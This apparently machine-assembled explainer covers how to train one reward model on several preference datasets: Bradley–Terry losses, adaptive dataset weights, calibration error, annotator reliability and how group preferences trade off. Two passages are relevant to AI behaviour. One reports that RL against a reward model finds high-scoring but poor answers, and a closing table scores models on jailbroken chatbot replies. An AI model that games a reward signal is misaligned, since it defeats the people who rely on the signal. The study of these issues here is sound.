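# Training one reward model on several preference datasets with weights that favour shared preferences

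## Reward models, preference datasets and calibration

A reward model is a neural network that gives a numerical score to an answer to a prompt. Developers of language models train it on people's choices between pairs of answers, then use its scores in place of human judgments because people could not read everything a language model writes during training. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It is useful where no program can check an answer. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, where a reader can prefer either poem but neither is correct.

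The choices often come from several datasets, gathered from different people for different purposes, and judgements about which answers are good differ between datasets. One approach is to compute a separate loss for each dataset and minimise a weighted sum of the losses, with weights meant to favour the judgements shared by all or most of the datasets.

### From a choice to a loss

Preference datasets are made up of preference pairs, each with a prompt, two answers, and a label recording which answer an annotator preferred. Annotators sometimes also rate how strong their preference is. Anthropic's early RLHF work used an eight-point scale running from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other, but Lambert notes that developers usually reduce such ratings to a binary label before training. The binary label doesn't record how strong the preference was or whether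 a second annotator would have agreed. The preferred answer is also not necessarily right, since both answers may be wrong.

To get from labels to scores, almost everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that each answer has a positive strength $p$, and that a judge picks A over B with probability $p_A/(p_A+p_B)$. Writing each strength as $e^{r}$, where $r$ is the score, gives

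$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The difference $r_A - r_B$ is the margin, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability. A margin of zero gives a probability of 0.5. Adding 10 to both scores leaves the margin unchanged, so a score of 3.1 has no meaning by itself. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out, it is not the probability that the answer is good.

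In practice the reward model is a language model with a small linear layer on top, the reward head, which converts the network's final internal state into one number. Training minimises the average over all pairs of

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ the chosen answer and $y_r$ the rejected one.

Suppose the model scores answer A at 1.2 and answer B at 0.4. The margin is 0.8, so the predicted probability that people prefer A is 0.69. If the annotator chose A, the loss is −ln 0.69, or 0.37. If the annotator chose B, the loss is −ln 0.31, or 1.17. The size of the loss's slope equals one minus the probability that the model gave to the actual label, so the label "A" widens the margin with a strength of 0.31, and the label "B" narrows it with a strength of 0.69. For a pair that the model already ranks correctly by a margin of 3, the strength is only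 0.05. Most of the training signal therefore comes from pairs that the model ranks wrongly or scores almost equally.

If 70 out of 100 annotators prefer A, the average loss is lowest when the predicted probability that A is preferred is exactly 0.7, which means a margin of ln(0.7/0.3), about 0.85. A margin of 3 also ranks A first, but it raises the average loss per label from 0.61 to 0.95. In principle, then, the loss favours margins that match the rate at which people choose each answer, not just margins with the right sign.

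### How developers use the score

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n selection, which leaves the language model unchanged. The language model writes n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. If four answers score 0.4, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, the user sees the second.

Rejection sampling fine-tunes the language model on the answers that the reward model scores highest. The developer collects many prompts, samples several answers to each (Lambert reports that successful implementations use 10 to 30 or more), keeps the best, and trains on them as if they were human-written examples. The developer can keep either the top answer to each prompt or the top answers in the whole collection. In Lambert's worked example, with five prompts and four answers each, the second method keeps two answers to one prompt and none to another, whose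 best answer scored only 0.6. The second method is harder to justify for a Bradley–Terry model. Both answers in a preference pair share a prompt, so adding any constant to all the scores for that prompt leaves the loss unchanged, and training therefore does not determine how scores compare between prompts.

The third use is reinforcement learning. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as PPO or GRPO adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Unchecked, this process finds high-scoring answers that read badly, because the reward model only approximates people's judgement. Lambert describes an Anthropic experiment in which researchers split a preference dataset in half, trained one reward model on each half, and optimised a language model against one of the two. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains in the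 score from that reward model stopped carrying over to the other.

The usual remedy is a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Training then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big),$$

where $\pi$ is the language model in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model it started from, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence: the average, over answers that $\pi$ writes, of the log-probability under $\pi$ minus the log-probability under $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. Most RLHF implementations still used this penalty in 2026, according to Lambert.

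The optimal solution to this problem multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to one, so the size of the reward margins matters. With β at 0.5, a margin of 0.8 multiplies the odds between two answers by about 5. Doubling every reward raises that factor to about 25. Best-of-n selection would return the same answers after the doubling, since it depends only on how the rewards rank them.

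### Why several datasets, and why they conflict

Teams combine preference datasets mainly because collecting human preference data is expensive. Lambert estimates that a small contract, with data delivered in weekly batches over about six weeks, costs roughly $500,000. Lambert also knows of no open model, as of 2026, whose developers have released all of their human preference data together with the methods for collecting it. Teams that can't afford such a contract use public datasets or substitute AI-written labels. Each public dataset covers a fairly narrow kind of task, so a general reward model needs more than one.

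Zeng, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *On Diversified Preferences of Large Language Model Alignment*, combined five of them:

| Dataset | What the pairs compare | Training pairs | Test pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Helpful | Replies in a chat, for helpfulness | 43,774 | 2,352 |
| Anthropic Harmless | Replies in a chat, for harmlessness | 42,537 | 2,312 |
| OpenAssistant OASST1 | Replies in volunteers' conversations | 18,165 | 957 |
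| OpenAI WebGPT | Answers to questions, written with web search | 17,106 | 901 |
| OpenAI Summarize | Summaries of a text | 92,858 | 2,000 |

In this kind of work, researchers usually treat a whole dataset as an annotator group, meaning a set of people whose judgements count as one source. This is a rough approximation, because datasets differ in much more than who annotated them. Zeng and colleagues trace disagreement to annotators' experience, education, religion and culture, and add that the same person may want different answers in different situations. Annotators' instructions also differ between datasets. Given a question about picking locks, an annotator asked for the more helpful reply may choose the detailed one, while an annotator asked for the less harmful reply may choose the refusal, even if both have the same preferences.

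There is some evidence that the conflict is real. Zeng and colleagues trained a separate reward model on each of five datasets, starting from the language model LLaMa2-7B. On their own datasets, the models picked the chosen answer 69% of the time on average. When the researchers averaged the five models' scores for each answer, accuracy fell to 58%, where guessing gives 50%. They read the fall as a sign of conflicting preferences, but conflict may not explain all of it. A model trained on summaries may have learned nothing useful about harmlessness, and the model with the largest scores dominates a plain average.

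If 90% of one dataset's annotators prefer A to B and only 30% of another's do, the first dataset's loss is lowest at a margin of 2.20 and the second's at −0.85. A single reward model has only one margin for the pair, so it cannot minimise both losses. Real datasets rarely contain the same pair, so the conflict usually arises between similar pairs.

The weighted objective makes the compromise explicit. For K datasets $D_1, \dots, D_K$,

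$$L(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \lambda_i L_i(\theta), \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{K} \lambda_i = 1,$$

where θ stands for the reward model's parameters, $L_i$ is the per-dataset loss (the average Bradley–Terry loss on the pairs from $D_i$) and $\lambda_i$ is the dataset weight. In the example, equal weights put the lowest loss at a predicted probability of 0.6, a margin of 0.41. Adaptive weighting recomputes the weights during training, with the aim of steering each update towards what the datasets have in common and away from what is peculiar to one of them. Zeng and colleagues, a group based largely at Tencent AI Lab, proposed the best-known version, MORE (for Multi-Objective Reward learning), which sets the weights from the gradients of the per-dataset losses.

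### Calibration

Accuracy, the usual measure of a reward model, is the share of test pairs on which the chosen answer gets the higher score. It ignores how much higher that score is. A model is calibrated if the probabilities it predicts match the rates at which people choose. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard illustration: of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) extends the definition to rankings. For pairs, this means that among all comparisons where the model predicts probability p for the first item, people should prefer that item in a fraction p of cases.

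Expected calibration error (ECE) turns this into a number. Take the model's confidence on each pair to be the probability it gives to whichever answer it scores higher, so that confidence runs from 0.5 to 1. Sort the N test pairs into M bins by confidence, and compute

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\, \big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|,$$

where $|B_m|$ is the number of pairs in bin m, acc is the share of them that the model gets right, and conf is its average confidence on them. Here is an invented example with 1,000 pairs and three bins:

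| Confidence | Pairs | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.67 | 400 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.02 | 0.0080 |
| 0.67–0.83 | 350 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.0175 |
| 0.83–1.00 | 250 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.0300 |

The ECE is the sum of the last column, 0.0555. This model is overconfident in every bin, and most overconfident where its confidence is highest. The ECE alone does not show this because it discards the sign of the gaps.

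Preference datasets usually list the chosen answer first, so if pairs are binned by the predicted probability that the first answer is preferred, the observed preference rate is 100% in every bin. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares methods for estimating reward models' uncertainty, avoids this by counting each pair in both orders, with the label reversed the second time. Using the confidence in the higher-scoring answer, as above, gives the same ECE if the bins are symmetrical about 0.5.

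Two models can have equal accuracy and very different calibration. A model that gives every test pair a margin of 0.85, in one direction or the other, has a confidence of 0.70. If it is right 70% of the time, its ECE is essentially zero. Doubling all its scores changes no comparison, so accuracy stays at 70%, but the margins rise to 1.7, the confidence to 0.85 and the ECE to 0.15. Temperature scaling, a common fix, reverses this by dividing a model's raw outputs by one number fitted on held-out data. It does not change accuracy, as *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes.

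The training loss itself is a plausible cause of overconfidence. In 2017, Guo and colleagues studied image and document classifiers and found that recent networks were more accurate than older ones but worse calibrated. They observed that once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can reduce the loss further just by becoming more confident. The same could happen to reward models, because most preference datasets give each pair a single label with no probability, such as 70%, attached.

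Accuracy and calibration tend to go together in current reward models. Thies and colleagues computed the expected calibration error of models on RewardBench 2, a benchmark where the model must pick the best of four answers, and found that it correlated strongly but imperfectly with accuracy. The correlation was weakest for mathematics and for following precise instructions.

In Zeng and colleagues' tests of LLaMa2-7B reward models on the Helpful and Harmless test sets, MORE had nearly the same accuracy as pooled training, which mixes all the datasets with no adaptive weights (72.32% against 72.40%), but about half the ECE (0.0143 against 0.0284). Both ECEs are small. Even a perfectly calibrated model would not have an ECE of zero on test sets of this size, because observed rates vary by chance. With about 2,300 pairs spread evenly over five bins, this variation alone produces an ECE of around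 0.015, so MORE's ECE is about as low as can be measured on these test sets. Whether a difference of this size improves the language model trained on the scores would have to be tested separately.

A reward model can also have a low ECE on pooled data and large errors for every group in the pool. For the pair discussed earlier, 90% of one group and 30% of another prefer A. If the groups are the same size, a predicted probability of 0.6 matches the pooled rate exactly but is off by 0.3 for each group.

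## Choosing the groups and measuring what they share

Whoever trains the reward model has to decide what each loss represents before setting the weights. Adaptive weighting is meant to steer the model away from whatever is peculiar to one dataset, which MORE calls "drift". That makes sense if the datasets differ because their annotators value different things, but the losses alone do not show whether that is why they differ.

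### What else differs between datasets

The most obvious difference between the datasets is the task. One of MORE's five datasets contains pairs of summaries and another contains pairs of answers written with web search, so a reward model can often identify which dataset a pair comes from by its prompt.

Chat datasets differ too, because their conversations cover different subjects. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) sorted the examples in three of them by subject. Anthropic's helpful and harmless data (HH-RLHF) was mostly about facts, while the newer Community Alignment dataset had more about morals, relationships and users' views of themselves.

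The datasets may also differ in who wrote the answers. A language model wrote the answers in HH-RLHF. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset takes both answers from Reddit comments and uses Reddit users' collective preference as the label, according to *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026). A reward model trained on this dataset learns what makes one person's comment more popular than another's, which may not help it much in comparing two fluent answers from language models.

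Finally, annotators answer different questions, as in the earlier lock-picking example. This can happen even within one dataset. PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset that *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) examines, separately records which of two answers people prefer overall, which is more helpful and which is safer.

Asking people different questions can produce large gaps between datasets. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) counted how often certain themes came up in what people wrote for two datasets. Words about tone appeared in 3.6% of records in HelpSteer2 and 25.5% in PRISM, and words about fairness in 0.7% and 11.5%. HelpSteer2's annotators were explaining why they preferred a particular answer, while PRISM's participants were describing in a survey what they wanted from AI in general. That difference alone could account for the gaps, so they don't show that PRISM's participants care more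 about fairness.

### Testing each dataset's model on the others

To measure how their datasets differed, Zeng and colleagues trained five copies of a small language model, Pythia-1.4B, as reward models, one on each dataset, and tested every copy on all five test sets. Training on one dataset tended to lower accuracy on the others. The table shows how each model did on its own dataset and the effect of averaging the five models' scores, which the researchers also did with LLaMa2-7B.

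| Test set | Accuracy of the model trained on that dataset | Accuracy of the five models' average score |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 67.8% | 55.7% |
| Harmless | 69.1% | 51.8% |
| OASST1 | 62.4% | 57.7% |
| WebGPT | 65.7% | 53.6% |
| Summarize | 62.6% | 55.5% |

Averaging reduced accuracy most on Harmless, almost to the level of guessing. Compared with the untrained model, training on Harmless shifted the distribution of rewards on the Harmless test pairs in a different direction from training on any of the other four, so the other four models probably outweighed the Harmless model in the average. Their distributions were similar in shape but had quite different averages and spreads. The size of a model's margins depends partly on how predictable its training labels were, so these differences do not show that some annotators felt more strongly than others.

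So a reward model trained on one of these datasets predicts the labels in another poorly, and Harmless differs most from the others. Unfamiliar comparisons may explain part of the loss in accuracy, as with the averaged LLaMa2-7B models, so the results don't establish that the people who labelled the datasets disagree.

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) gives some evidence for this explanation. Its experiment trained reward heads on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets and tested all of them on the same pairs, with labels from a single reward model. The size of the learned margins and how well the training comparisons covered those in the test set both helped to explain the differences in accuracy. In another cross-dataset test, *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) found that the model trained on a dataset usually did best on that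 dataset's test pairs. One of its three datasets was UltraFeedback, whose labels come from an AI model, so an advantage there is not evidence about annotators' culture or religion.

The results from Zeng and colleagues' larger models are another reason for doubt. With LLaMa2-7B, one model trained on all five datasets averaged 70.1%, slightly better than the 69.3% that separate models averaged on their own datasets. A single model can do this if it applies one standard to summaries and another to chat, but not if the datasets often give opposite labels to pairs it cannot distinguish.

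### Disagreement or error

Two annotators who label the same pair differently may have different preferences, or one of them may have labelled it carelessly. A dataset full of careless labels will look unusual in much the same way as a dataset of unusual opinions.

One approach is to estimate each annotator's reliability along with the rewards. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, add one number per worker to the Bradley–Terry model:

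$$P(A \succ B \mid s) = \sigma\big(\beta_s (r_A - r_B)\big), \qquad -1 \le \beta_s \le 1.$$

A worker with $\beta_s = 1$ follows the shared rewards, a worker with $\beta_s = 0$ chooses at random, and a worker with $\beta_s = -1$ systematically chooses the wrong answer. The algorithm alternates between estimating the rewards and estimating the reliabilities, so it needs no test questions with known answers.

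The researchers tested the method on two datasets where the truth is known. In one, 4,091 workers made about 250,000 judgements of which of two faces was older. The method's accuracy was 79.21%, compared with 79.01% for the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. On a smaller dataset about the difficulty of reading passages, the figures were 69.59% and 68.04%. These gains are small, but the method was much more robust than ordinary Bradley–Terry when the researchers added simulated spammers, up to 44% of the workforce.

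The model assumes that each item has one true reward, which is fine for ages but much less so for values. Suppose 80% of annotators prefer long answers and 20% prefer short ones. The fitted rewards will favour long answers, and the 20% will get a negative $\beta_s$. After that, whenever one of them picks a short answer, the algorithm lowers that answer's score, so it treats their vote as a vote for the long answer.

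A safer test of error compares each annotator's ratings with their own earlier ones. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for cases in PRISM where one person had rated nearly identical prompts and answers more than once. In 136 of 683 such cases, about 20%, the two ratings were at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They then examined 44 inconsistent cases with identical text and judged that in 25 of them the person had no real preference to report. For example, one annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. In another 14, there were several reasonable ways to judge the answer, and the person had apparently used a different one each time.

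The researchers also used PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful prompts are. When annotators rated prompts with the same meaning but different wording, 16.7% of their pairs of ratings differed by more than 30 points.

Dropping inconsistent annotators changes the result. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average, and filtering out highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues describe this as a directional bias in inconsistent ratings. A simpler explanation may be that careless ratings drift towards the middle of the scale, which lowers the average if most prompts are fairly harmful. Either way, a developer who filters by consistency also shifts the standard of harm, and nobody has yet shown that such filtering produces a better reward model.

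Consistency checks also miss some differences in interpretation. If one annotator always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another always takes it to mean supportive, both will pass, and their disagreement will look like a difference in values when it is partly a difference in how they read the question.

### What anonymous labels cannot show

Most preference datasets don't record who gave each label. HH-RLHF, for instance, has no demographic or subgroup annotations (*MixDPO*, 2026). *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) proved that this puts a hard limit on what can be learned.

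If each label comes from a random, unidentified person, no quantity of labels can distinguish a population where everyone is indifferent between answers A and B from one where half the people choose A 90% of the time and the other half choose it 10% of the time. The labels split evenly in both populations. But the margins do not vary in the first, while in the second they are +2.20 for half the people and −2.20 for the rest, a variance of 4.83.

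The proof covers M-estimators, a broad class of methods that choose the parameters minimising a sum of one loss term per data point. Training a reward model with the Bradley–Terry loss is an example. Suppose such a method tries to estimate the variance V of people's margins. Each label for A adds some term $\rho(A,B;V)$ to the loss, and each label for B adds $\rho(B,A;V)$. With enough data, the average contribution of the pair is

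$$\bar p\,\rho(A,B;V) + (1-\bar p)\,\rho(B,A;V),$$

where $\bar p$ is the average, over people, of the probability of choosing A. The population enters this expression only through $\bar p$. Two populations with the same $\bar p$ therefore lead to the same estimate of V, however much they differ, and the estimate must be wrong for at least one of them. No choice of ρ helps.

A second result in the paper is stronger in that it covers every algorithm: none can reliably learn from anonymous labels which answer has the higher average reward. One of the proofs multiplies everyone's rewards in a population by a large number γ, then adds indifferent people until only one person in γ has an opinion. Each answer's average reward stays the same, but as γ grows, the labels approach coin flips, which carry no information about the ranking.

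The paper also gives an example with more ordinary numbers. Nine people in ten slightly prefer the second of two answers, with a margin of 0.5, and the tenth finds that answer offensive, with a margin of −10.5. The average margin is −0.6, in favour of the first answer, but 56% of labels will favour the second.

Dataset names help only a little in weighted training. A developer can use them to estimate each dataset's average preference rate and compare these averages, but not to measure how much opinions vary within a dataset. Changing the dataset weights won't reveal that variation either.

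The missing information is which labels came from the same person, and two labels per person are enough. In the divided population above, someone who has chosen A once will choose it again with probability 0.82, while in the indifferent population the probability is 0.5. Shirali and colleagues train a model to predict the probability that one person gives two particular labels. For two choices of A, this is 0.41 in the divided population, compared with the 0.25 expected if everyone were alike. The difference, 0.16, is the variance of people's choice probabilities. Converting it to a variance of margins requires an approximation that works best when people differ little. For the divided population, it gives 2.56, while the true value is 4.83.

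With more information, a reward model can learn only from what all the groups agree on. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that one group prefers A to B 90% of the time and another does 30% of the time. If one member of each group labels the pair, both choose A with probability 0.27 and both choose B with probability 0.07. When they agree, they choose A 79% of the time, which corresponds to a margin of 1.35. This is exactly the sum of the two groups' margins, 2.20 and −0.85, so dividing it by two gives their average.

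Shirali and colleagues tested this on HH-RLHF prompts and answers with three simulated types of user, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. A reward model trained on agreed labels matched the true average reward on 93.9% of test pairs, compared with 89.6% for one trained on anonymous labels. However, the researchers redrew the simulated labels for each pair until all three types agreed, which would be slow and expensive with real annotators.

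### Looking for personal preferences in PRISM and Community Alignment

PRISM and Community Alignment both record who gave each label. In PRISM, about 1,500 people from 75 countries talked to 21 language models and rated the answers from 1 to 100. Some conversations were about anything the participant liked, and others were meant to be about values or controversial subjects. Community Alignment has about 15,000 participants in five countries, who pick the best of four answers. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) points out that PRISM's ratings allow comparisons between any two answers to a prompt, while Community Alignment does not rank the three answers the participant did not pick. In both datasets, people label answers to prompts they wrote themselves, so participants differ in what they ask as well as in what they like.

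Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, used these datasets to ask how much of people's preferences is shared and how much is personal. They start from an existing reward model, run each prompt and answer through it, and keep its final internal state, a list of 4,096 numbers written $e(x,y)$. The reward for user u is then

$$r_u(x,y) = e(x,y)^\top V(\bar w + \delta_u).$$

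The matrix V contains K directions in the space of internal states, each of which may represent something people like or dislike. The weights $\bar w$ are the same for everyone, and $\delta_u$ is user u's deviation from them. Training fits V, $\bar w$ and all the deviations together, using the Bradley–Terry loss with separate penalties on the sizes of the shared part and the personal parts. Weights can be negative, so the same direction can raise the reward for one user and lower it for another.

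After training, anyone can set every $\delta_u$ to zero and see what is lost. The remaining direction, $V\bar w$, is "shared" only in the sense that it is the common part of a model fitted to everybody's labels, with each person counting in proportion to the number of pairs they contributed. Some users may disagree with it.

For Community Alignment, the researchers used 200 English-speaking users with a median of 225 pairs each and held out a fifth of the conversation turns for testing. The base reward model chose the preferred answer 63.97% of the time. The new method improved on this by 3.0 ± 0.4 percentage points. None of the gain came from the personal terms, which changed accuracy by −0.07 ± 0.19 points. LoRe, an earlier method that gives each user a single set of non-negative weights, scored 3.2 points below the base model. It reached 99.5% accuracy on its training pairs but 61% on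 new ones, so it had mostly memorised the training pairs.

Removing the penalty, which might have suppressed the personal terms, made no difference, and neither did looking only at users with more than 200 pairs. The researchers also tried adapting the model to 60 people it had never seen. The shared direction alone was right on 66.6% of their pairs. Learning a personal deviation from five pairs reduced this to 65.4%, and with 50 pairs it was still only 66.1%.

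The result on PRISM was similar. The shared direction beat the base model, 63.3% to 59.0%, but a direction fitted to a particular user predicted that user's choices no better than one fitted to somebody else. PRISM has much less data per person, so the method may have been unable to detect personal preferences there. *EXACT* (2026) reports an average of about 19.5 comparisons per user, with only about 10 for some.

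As a check, Eldagla and colleagues planted opposing preferences in the PRISM data. They divided the users into two groups, picked a direction in the space of internal states, and altered the real answer pairs so that one group consistently preferred answers further along that direction and the other group preferred the opposite. With 15 pairs per user, accuracy on held-out pairs rose from 0.54 with nothing planted to 0.83 with the planted preferences. Each user's own direction then scored 0.88, against 0.57 for a single direction for all users. In a separate test with 60 synthetic users who often disagreed about the same answers, a user's own direction beat another user's by 0.40.

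These controls show that the method works when personal preferences are strong, but real differences in taste could be far smaller than the planted ones and go unnoticed. The weakest signal the researchers planted in PRISM was half as long as the typical difference between two answers' internal states. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the component of such a difference along a random direction is usually about 1/64 of its length, so a signal planted along a random direction was roughly 32 times as large as the component it replaced.

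The authors accept much of this. They say that their controls do not rule out weaker preferences or preferences encoded in some other way, and that they used only two datasets and one base model. Even with synthetic users, the method matched only about half to their own planted direction. *PEARL* (2026) provides some evidence on the other side. It used the 18.5% of PRISM interactions that had four answers and clearly different ratings, and reports that participants' stated preferences do carry information about their behaviour.

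An equally important limit for choosing groups is that Eldagla and colleagues fitted one term per person, not one per country or age group. Several hundred people together supply far more data than one person, so a difference too small to detect in individuals might still show up between groups.

Their appendix includes a control that the cross-dataset test lacked. They split 941 Community Alignment users into two halves and fitted a shared direction to each. The direction from one half was right on 67.0% of the other half's pairs, compared with 67.2% for that half's own direction. The direction fitted to PRISM was right on 59.8% of Community Alignment pairs, compared with 70.5% for Community Alignment's own direction in the same set of experiments. Accuracy therefore fell by 0.2 percentage points when the people changed within a dataset and by nearly 11 when the dataset changed. The larger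 drop could come from differences in the participants, the prompts, the models that wrote the answers or the way labels were collected.

High accuracy could even come from punctuation. LoRe's published code formatted each chosen answer as plain text and each rejected answer as a list with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could pick the chosen answer by looking for brackets. Accuracy was about 98%, but fell to about 59% after Eldagla and colleagues formatted both answers the same way.

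### A procedure for choosing groups

These results suggest doing the work in roughly this order.

1. Look for groups inside a dataset before treating whole datasets as groups. This requires annotator identities, but it keeps the task, the instructions and the labelling scale the same. If the data has only dataset names, use them, and describe the results as differences between datasets.
2. Put all answers in one format. Then check that a simple model which sees only length and punctuation cannot predict the labels.
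3. Give every group the same few hundred pairs with the same instructions, and show some pairs to the same person twice. Compare how often people agree with themselves, with members of their own group and with members of other groups. If people agree with outsiders as often as with their own group, the grouping captures no disagreement. With 500 pairs, each agreement rate has a standard error of about two percentage points, so finding smaller differences takes more pairs.
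4. Train a model on each group and test it on the others, as Zeng and colleagues did, but also split each group in half at random and test one half's model on the other half. Only a loss clearly larger than the loss between halves is evidence of a difference between groups.
5. Give a group its own loss if a group-specific term improves predictions on that group's held-out pairs, and otherwise merge it with another. Before merging, plant a difference of realistic size in the data and check that the test detects it. If it doesn't, the group needs more labels before anyone can say whether it differs.

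## What fixed dataset weights do

A developer who mixes several datasets and trains on the mixture has already chosen dataset weights, perhaps without noticing. The pooled loss is an average over all pairs, so a dataset with $n_i$ of the N pairs gets the weight $\lambda_i = n_i/N$. Zeng and colleagues point this out and warn that the reward model will drift towards the largest dataset. For their five datasets, the weights would be:

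| Dataset | Weight under pooling | Average uses of each pair after resampling to 40,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 20.4% | 0.91 |
| Harmless | 19.8% | 0.94 |
| OASST1 | 8.5% | 2.20 |
| WebGPT | 8.0% | 2.34 |
| Summarize | 43.3% | 0.43 |

A reward model for a chat assistant would take 43% of its loss from summaries, simply because that dataset is the biggest.

The obvious alternative to size-proportional weights is equal weights. Zeng and colleagues approximated this by resampling about 40,000 pairs from each dataset, which repeats WebGPT pairs and discards more than half of Summarize. Multiplying each per-dataset loss by 0.2 would keep every pair, but a WebGPT pair would count 5.4 times as much as a Summarize pair. In their preliminary experiments, resampling did not significantly affect performance. Their pooled baseline apparently used the resampled data too. If so, they compared adaptive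 weights with roughly equal weights, not size-proportional ones.

Equal weights are not neutral either, because they depend on how the developer counts datasets. Helpful and Harmless, the two halves of HH-RLHF, together get 40% of the total weight if the developer counts them as two datasets, but 25% if the developer counts them as one.

### Hard examples

Equal weights do not give datasets equal influence at every training step, because a pair produces a larger gradient when the model gives its label a lower probability. If the model gives the labels in one dataset a probability of 0.9 and those in another 0.6, the gradient with respect to the reward difference is four times as large for each pair in the second dataset. Zeng and colleagues mention this as another way a reward model can drift.

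How much it matters depends on why the examples are hard. Suppose a fraction q of a group prefers the first of two answers, and the model predicts p. Labels for the first answer widen the margin with strength 1 − p, and labels for the second narrow it with strength p. The average pull is

$$q(1-p) - (1-q)p = q - p.$$

If the labels are random with even odds and the model predicts 0.5, each label produces a large gradient, but the gradients cancel on average and leave only noise. A group that consistently disagrees with the model produces a gradient in a consistent direction, and the dataset weight multiplies it.

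### What a weight buys

Now suppose that several groups judge the same pair, and a fraction $q_i$ of group i prefers the first answer. Training settles where the weighted pulls balance:

$$\sum_i \lambda_i (q_i - p) = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = \sum_i \lambda_i q_i = \bar q.$$

The best prediction is therefore the weighted average of the groups' rates. Group i's loss at this prediction splits into two parts:

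$$-q_i \ln \bar q - (1-q_i)\ln(1-\bar q) = H(q_i) + \mathrm{KL}(q_i \,\|\, \bar q),$$

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = q\ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}.$$

The entropy $H(q_i)$ is the loss the group would have even with its own reward model, because its members disagree with each other. The KL divergence is the extra loss from sharing a score with the other groups.

Take the earlier example, in which group A prefers the first answer 90% of the time and group B 30% of the time.

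| Weights (A / B) | Predicted probability | Extra loss for A | Extra loss for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 / 0.0 | 0.90 | 0 | 1.03 |
| 0.8 / 0.2 | 0.78 | 0.05 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| 0.2 / 0.8 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.03 |
| 0.0 / 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.79 | 0 |

If A supplies 80% of the pairs, pooling gives the second row, and B's extra loss is about ten times A's. Moving to equal weights raises A's loss by 0.18 and lowers B's by 0.34. The ratio of the weights sets how much one dataset's loss can rise in return for a given fall in the other's. At 0.8 and 0.2, a small change in the prediction that lowers A's loss also lowers the weighted total as long as B's loss rises by less than four times as much.

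The first answer scores higher whenever A has more than a third of the weight. A needs less than half because its members agree with each other more than B's do. This difference in agreement also makes raw losses harder to compare. With equal weights, B's total loss is 0.79 and A's is 0.55, even though the compromise raises A's loss further above its minimum. A rule based only on total loss would treat B as needing more help.

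None of these weights produces a score that is calibrated for both groups. The prediction of 0.78, for instance, is off by 0.12 for A and by 0.48 for B. *PEBS* (2026) describes the same problem for individuals, where the pooled model fits an average rater who matches no actual annotator. The weights also determine which mixture the model is calibrated to. If a developer trains with equal weights and then deploys the model to a population that is 80% A, the prediction of 0.60 will be 0.18 too low. If the aim is calibration to a population, the weights should match the groups' shares of that population, even though this favours the larger group. *PAFO* (2026) notes that reward models trained on mixed data tend to learn the majority's preferences. How much minorities lose in practice has to be measured separately.

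### When the prompt reveals the dataset

The trade-off exists only for pairs that the model must score the same way for every group. Where the prompt identifies the dataset, a model with enough capacity and training would learn the same scores under any positive weights.

Most prompts in the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF are innocent requests, while crowdworkers wrote most of those in the harmlessness half to provoke harmful answers. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) found that reward models trained on both halves learned to judge answers to the harmful prompts by harmlessness and answers to the rest by helpfulness. To create a real conflict between the two standards, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard.

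They then tested LLaMA-2-7B reward models on 187 pairs, each with a safe answer and a "jailbroken" one from a chatbot tricked into complying with a harmful request. The table also gives their accuracy at picking the more helpful answer to ordinary prompts.

| Training labels | Jailbroken answer scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
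| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

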